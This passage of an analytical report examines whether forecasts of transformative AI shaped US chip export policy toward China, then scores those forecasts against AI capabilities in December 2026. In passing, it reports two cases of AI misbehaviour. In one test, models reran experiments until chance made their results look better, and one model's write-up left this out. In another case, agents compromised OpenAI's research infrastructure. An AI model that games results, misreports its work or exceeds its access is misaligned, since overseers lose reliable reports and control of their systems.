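In July the administration changed its mind. Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and he linked the H20 to the trade deal over rare earth magnets. Developers become dependent on a supplier over years of writing software for its chips, so someone who expected powerful AI within eighteen months would see little benefit in such dependence. Lutnick may have assumed that AI would develop more slowly than Clark expected, or he may not have considered the timing.

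A denial of short timelines may have influenced policy. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI and favoured selling chips abroad, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had proved wrong. His post was a general comment on the state of AI, made after the decision to allow H20 sales. He did not give this view as a reason for the sales, so the post is not evidence that the reversal relied on a timeline claim. But at least one person close to the decision had thought about timelines and reached the opposite view to Anthropic's.

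The administration approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, a few days after Chhabra used his forecast to argue against doing so. Lawfare describes the theory behind the new policy as a break with years of bipartisan agreement. On this theory, the United States does better by selling chips to China than by leaving the market to Chinese companies. American chipmakers earn billions, and the Treasury collects 25 per cent.

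The government's 25 per cent fee would have raised about $2.5 billion for the Treasury if companies had completed all the roughly $10 billion of sales it had licensed by July 2026. That is a useful sum if the chips do little harm, but it would seem tiny to anyone who believed the chips would help decide who led when transformative AI arrived. According to Citizen Portal, members at the January hearing asked whether the fee reduced the security risk. It does so only by making the chips more expensive.

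The argument's role is graded "absent" for the H20 block, its reversal and the H200 approval. Clark and Chhabra linked the two chips to claims that gave a date for transformative AI, but they were witnesses and had no say in the decisions. No member of Congress or official is known to have repeated their claims when discussing the sales.

### The rules of January and November 2026

BIS set the terms for H200 sales in a rule dated 13 January 2026. Exporters had to certify that the chips would not serve military purposes, and buyers could not give the Chinese military or security services the chips or remote access to them. Two weeks later Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick about the rule, and the House Select Committee on China (2026) published the letter.

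Moolenaar argued that no company could honestly make the promise the rule required. His committee had obtained Nvidia documents showing that the company's staff helped DeepSeek train more efficiently. In one internal report, Nvidia staff boasted that DeepSeek's V3 model had needed only 2.788 million GPU hours (hours of work by a single chip) on the H800. At the time, DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist and looked like an ordinary research company. Later reports, based on Chinese procurement records, said that military hospitals and mobilisation planners were using its models. Moolenaar reasoned that if Nvidia couldn't tell this would happen, other sellers couldn't either. He wanted the military conditions strictly enforced, even if that meant no H200s went to China.

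The letter is unusually good evidence for a grade of "absent". Moolenaar had chaired the hearing at which Clark gave his date and had questioned him about chips, and his committee had received Clark's written argument about the 2026-2027 window. Seven months after the hearing, he asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick for almost the policy Anthropic wanted, but cited only the military and cybersecurity risks of Chinese models. Either he found the forecast unconvincing or he thought Lutnick would.

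Faisal reported that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under the licences, although it had earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in the previous quarter.

The rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the Huang scandal. Chinese companies had been renting chips in other countries for years, and in its last days the Biden administration had issued a restriction that the Trump administration later undid. Because the problem was not new, the scandal is the most likely reason BIS acted when it did.

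By then the administration was talking openly about very advanced AI. Trump had met technology executives in September to discuss "super intelligence", and the State Department had ordered its staff to use that wording in official communications, according to headlines in Nextgov, which published Dille's article. No official is known to have said that the chip rules were tightened because superintelligence was expected soon. The State Department's order concerned vocabulary and doesn't show that officials expected this. The rule is graded "absent", but that grade is based on short accounts of the rule, and the reasons BIS printed alongside the text would be better evidence.

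### Research on whether hearings change decisions

Political science research on the purpose of hearings gives some reason to doubt that a single forecast had much influence. The central argument of *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, is that partisanship and close competition for control of government shape the information legislators collect. Members need outside experts because they are not specialists themselves, but they also choose which experts to hear.

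For an earlier article, *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), the same three researchers built a dataset covering 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018 and 755,540 witnesses. They compared the kinds of witnesses that committees invited and how much analytical information each kind provided. They found that partisan considerations affected how much committees turned to outsiders and which outsiders they chose.

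This fits the 2026 hearings, which no longer featured witnesses from Anthropic or claims about when transformative AI would arrive. Senate Banking invited only one witness, Huang, to its December 2026 hearing, according to the committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. He was a good choice for senators' questions about smuggling, but not for questions about how long the American lead had to last.

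Counting witnesses shows what information a committee asked for, but not what members did with it. Ban and colleagues open their book with a hearing at which the committee did seem to want information. Senator Lamar Alexander held it on 3 March 2020 to help Congress decide how to respond to COVID-19, although he still thought that most people in the United States were at low risk. A chairman can therefore ask for advice about a threat he does not yet take very seriously. Moolenaar's hearing in June 2025 was partly like this, since some members were plainly hearing new things about AI. But he and Krishnamoorthi had both favoured tight chip controls for years, and the witnesses all agreed with them.

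Ju Yeon Park, one of the three researchers, has also studied grandstanding, in which members use hearings to send political messages. For *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Park scored how much members grandstanded in their statements in House hearings from 1997 to 2016. Grandstanding was more common among minority-party members when the other party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and in committees on subjects where the president has most of the power, such as foreign affairs and national security.

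Democrats were in the minority at the chip hearings of 2025 and 2026, and the president and his Commerce Department could approve the H20 or H200 without asking Congress, so a member who objected could do little at a hearing except say so. Members in that position tend to have more use for a striking line about the Chinese military than for an expert's estimate of when AI will reach some level. But Ro Khanna, who was in the minority, made a real request for information when he asked how soon tests for AI models had to be ready.

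Grandstanding can also matter. The senators who confronted Huang made it more embarrassing for colleagues to oppose the chip bills that week, though they probably learned little about AI from him.

### Influence that a hearing cannot show

Timeline claims may have had much more influence in private than in public. AI companies and advocacy groups meet members and their staff outside hearings, officials receive classified briefings, and staff write many of the questions and statements that members read out. The public record would look the same if a staff member convinced that AGI would arrive by 2027 had persuaded a senator to support the Chip Security Act, then written a speech about smuggling because smuggling is easier to explain.

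Some evidence supports this interpretation. Krishnamoorthi and Representative Nathaniel Moran both came to the June 2025 hearing with views about transformative AI, which they must have got from briefings, staff or their own reading.

It is harder to show that these views changed decisions on chips. Krishnamoorthi already supported the controls, and the military argument gave him enough reason to. If private timeline claims had strongly influenced policy, its details would probably reflect them, for example through short deadlines in the Chip Security Act or bans that lasted through a forecast period. Instead, the deadlines got longer during drafting and the Blackwell ban got shorter.

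Nvidia, which had money, lobbyists and the president's attention, used its private influence in the other direction and persuaded the White House to help remove the GAIN AI Act. Some accounts of private discussions within the administration have since become public. The Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify* reports an Axios allegation that Lutnick was the only Cabinet official to resist Trump's attempts to stop advanced chips from reaching Chinese AI companies through other countries. That account is about who wanted enforcement. Any arguments among officials about when AGI would arrive have not become public in the same way.

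Internal papers would be the best test of whether the argument influenced decisions. Staff at BIS or the National Security Council probably wrote memos on the options before the H20 and H200 decisions. If they compared the effects of a sale under different arrival dates for powerful AI, and based their recommendation on one of those dates, the grade should rise to "relied on by a decision-maker". If the memos cover only revenue, Huawei's progress and military use, the argument was absent in private too.

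Drafts of the bills could also help. A historian could check whether a deadline or the length of a ban changed soon after a briefing on AI timelines, and ask the staff who changed it why. Lobbying disclosures are less useful, because they list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not what its lobbyists said.

One could also compare members whose offices received such briefings with members of the same party and committee whose offices did not. But companies prefer to brief people who are already interested, so the briefed members might have supported the controls anyway. A briefing given to a whole committee on a fixed date would be a fairer test if members had stated their positions beforehand.

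A simpler opportunity was due within weeks, on 17 December 2026. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Senate Banking had authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily that day. A senator could ask him whether, before he approved the H200, anyone had given him a forecast of when AGI would arrive, and whether it had affected his decision.

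## How the dated forecasts stand in December 2026

None of the deadlines that witnesses gave Congress for powerful AI had passed by 5 December 2026. The nearest was Jack Clark's, late 2026 or early 2027. By December, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could do some research tasks that would take a skilled person days. But it still needed human help with much of that work, misread simple pictures and struggled to invent research methods as good as recent human ones. Clark's date will probably be too early by Anthropic's full definition of powerful AI. Tarun Chhabra's forecast runs until January 2029 and could still come true.

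### What would count as a country of geniuses

Clark did not explain the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" to the Select Committee. It comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that lists six properties such a system would have. Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. He repeated the list in January 2026, so Anthropic was still using it after both of its witnesses had testified.

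| Property | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Met in parts of mathematics, not across most fields |
| Uses every interface open to a person working remotely, with more skill than the most capable people | Has the interfaces but not the skill |
| Works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks | Hours about half the time, days with supervision, weeks not shown |
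| Controls existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Met, but easy to meet |
| Can run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed | Hard for outsiders to score |
| Copies work separately or together, as people would | Met for small teams; "as people would" is too vague to score |

### Ability across fields

The evidence is strongest in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also cites a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but these results would meet any reasonable equivalent standard. AI systems also improved quickly. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below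 10 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and a few months later Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

AI research is a harder case, and it matters because a system that excelled at it might be able to build its own successor. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique. Epoch then compared the results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models reran almost identical experiments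 until random variation made their results look better, and Sol's write-up did not mention this.

Many good researchers would also fail to match a successful published method if asked to invent a technique on demand, so the test does not show that the models were worse than an ordinary researcher. But they fell far short of Amodei's standard, which is a Nobel Prize winner. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did not match its results either, which suggests that carrying out the idea was also difficult.

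AI does much better when it can use a score to measure its progress. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to reduce faults such as deception in small models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two less encouraging case studies and warns that most tests cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

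Amodei also expected powerful AI to write "extremely good novels". People will disagree about whether a novel meets that standard, so the standard is of little use for scoring his forecast.

### Working alone

The research group METR rates AI by the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cites METR's figures for tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts. Their length rose from about 40 minutes in 2024 to six hours in 2025 and twelve hours in early 2026.

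In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Amodei's definition allows an AI to ask for clarification, so answering its questions would not count against it, but correcting its mistakes would. OpenAI's figure does not separate these two kinds of intervention.

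OpenAI published further figures in November showing that agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs AI models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). These results look worse than METR's twelve-hour figure, probably because METR's tasks are more self-contained than the requests researchers make at work.

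Epoch also tried the best models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average. Work of that quality can save a colleague a lot of time, but someone still has to find and fix what falls short. None of these results comes close to showing that AI can work alone for weeks.

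### Seeing and using a computer

AI agents can already read, speak, browse the internet and operate a mouse, but they are weakest at understanding what is on the screen. *TuringSpace (2026)* tested them on interactive versions of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Misreading the screen caused 57.1 per cent of failures, most often because a model misjudged depth. Only 7.4 per cent came from interacting with the screen, such as by clicking and dragging.

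Kelly and colleagues found a similar weakness on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on one try, but got every repeat and close variant right for an average of 85.8 per cent. Errors in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped with these much less than with text.

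The test consists of questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it overstates how often AI fails at easy questions in general. Even so, unreliable answers matter more when an agent works alone for days, because the agent may base all its later work on a mistake.

The models are better than people at some visual judgements. In *FlowBench (2026)*, GPT-6 Astra answered 85.6 per cent of questions about distance thresholds correctly, compared with 71.3 per cent for people, although the model and the people answered different sets of questions. Amodei's definition requires more, since it compares AI with the most capable people in the world.

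### Copies, speed and machines

Clark described agents that supervise other agents and divide a project among them, so small teams of copies already exist. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent labour for every day of human labour. That is a large workforce for one company but far smaller than a country's. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay that repeats the definition, gives the imagined country 50 million people.

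To tell whether a company could run millions of copies of a model, outsiders would have to know how many chips the company trained it on and how many each copy needs. Amodei expected clusters to be large enough for this by about 2027. Agents write code much faster than people do, but their experiments still take time to run, a limit that his definition allows for.

The property about robots and laboratory equipment is less useful because any program that can send commands over the internet can operate a connected machine. The definition sets no standard for how well powerful AI must operate one.

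### "Could be buildable" and "will be built"

Clark's forecast has fared differently under his two descriptions of powerful AI. The looser one, a major advance beyond the systems of June 2025, has clearly come true. In his written statement to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, he reported that Claude Opus 4 had sped up the training of another model by 200 per cent, half the speedup an experienced engineer achieved. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the training 52 times as fast on what appears to be the same task.

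Nobody is known to have built powerful AI by the stricter description, a "country of geniuses". Clark seems to have changed his expectations. In May 2026 he put the chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more, and he did not expect it in 2026. He also thought that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. A country of geniuses would surely include some good AI researchers, so these views are hard to reconcile with powerful AI in late 2026, though they leave early 2027 possible.

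OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about a year after Clark's window ends. It has made some progress. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The same article reports that Anthropic said in June that AI could not yet design its successor without human help.

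Clark's wording makes the forecast harder to settle, because a system "could be buildable" even if no one builds it. A company might have the chips and methods in March 2027 but decide not to build the system because of cost or safety. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in the summer of 2026, when it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure.

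The question could fairly be settled at the end of 2027. Companies need months to train and test a large model, so if one meets the definition by then, it could arguably have been built in early 2027. If none does, it will be hard to believe that anyone could have built one much earlier, because these companies are spending so much to be first.

Laboratories also have systems the public has not seen. OpenAI was experimenting with Astra models in July and August while still preparing them for release. A member of the team behind *Research acceleration* warned that, by default, self-improving AI "will only be seen inside a few frontier AI labs". A company could therefore meet Clark's deadline without anyone outside knowing for months. But OpenAI's report, which covers its internal work, says people still set the priorities and judge the results. According to FutureSearch, Google's model card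 for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's threshold for automating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027 at about 30 per cent.

Chhabra's forecast is easier to test because it will be wrong if nobody has built powerful AI by 20 January 2029. OpenAI's target date and the end of the period Clark gave in May both fall before then. Chhabra's forecast is plausible, but "will be built" conveys more confidence than Clark's 60 per cent.

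One deadline has passed. In 2023 Amodei told senators there was a substantial risk that AI would supply the missing knowledge for a biological attack within two to three years. By June 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 was scoring over 80 out of 100 on Anthropic's tests of designing and acquiring dangerous pathogens, according to Clark's statement. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored much lower on those tests, but it refused only 4 of 24 questions about biological weapons that experts considered concerning. High scores do not prove that an amateur could succeed in a laboratory, but the capability moved in the direction Amodei predicted, and his warning has held up fairly well.

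### What would count against Miller and Mahnken

Miller doubted that AI was heading towards a discontinuous leap. A sudden jump out of line with earlier trends would be evidence against him, perhaps caused by AI improving itself at an accelerating rate. Naam (2026) takes a sceptical view of that possibility in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

The rise in FrontierMath scores may not be such a jump, though it looks like one. GPT-5.5 reached about 75 per cent in between, and scores can climb steeply when many of the problems are about equally hard. METR's figures show rapid growth without an obvious break. Amodei describes progress as a "smooth, unyielding increase" and still expects powerful AI soon. So Miller could be right about the leap and Chhabra about the date.

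Miller also expected AI to transform the economy over many years. A very large rise in output across most industries within a year or two would contradict that forecast. Hong and colleagues wrote in October that AI's economic impact seemed to be growing more slowly than its test scores, which is consistent with the forecast so far. But because Miller gave no deadline, this part of his forecast is easier to disprove than to confirm.

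Thomas Mahnken told the Select Committee that AI's development was difficult, perhaps impossible, to predict. A few specific forecasts have come true, which is some evidence against the claim that prediction is impossible. OpenAI announced its research-intern goal in autumn 2025 and met it on time, although it chose the definition and controlled much of the work. Clark reported that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra thought it reasonable to expect AI to do 100-hour tasks by the end of 2026, which can soon be tested against METR's measurements.

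Forecasters have predicted overall trends better than particular abilities. Few people in 2025 would have predicted models that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis yet sometimes miscount coffee mugs. The phrase "difficult to predict" describes this reasonably well but is too vague to score.

### How far ahead the United States is

In their advice on chips, the witnesses assumed that controls would preserve an American lead. The United States still led in December 2026, with the best Chinese models some months behind. That gap is close to the six months Clark estimated in June 2025 and the seven months Yusuf Mahmood estimated in April 2026.

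A single number does not show the large differences between tasks. In Clark's 2025 figures, DeepSeek's updated R1 sped up another model's training by 8.5 per cent, less than an American model released seven months earlier did. But R1 beat Anthropic's latest models at the time on the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons. *HumanSightBench (2026)* compared models on 21 visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11, and the Chinese models Qwen-3.8-Max and Seed-Evolving did so in seven between them. These results cover only vision, where they do not suggest that Chinese developers are far behind.

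A lead of a few months can still matter when progress is fast. The length of tasks that AI can finish, as measured by METR, grew about ninefold between 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a developer seven months ahead would have AI that could finish tasks three to four times as long as a competitor's AI could.

The stable gap is consistent with the witnesses' view that the controls work, but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be if their developers could buy American chips freely. America's lead in models is surprisingly small compared with its lead in chips. Huawei produces 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as America does, according to David Feith's figures. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap in models by smuggling and renting chips, distilling American models and finding more efficient methods.

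Chhabra's emphasis on chips may turn out to be more right about running powerful AI than about inventing it. If a Chinese company copied the methods for building one genius-level AI six months after an American company developed them, it would still need an enormous number of chips to run a country's worth of such AIs.
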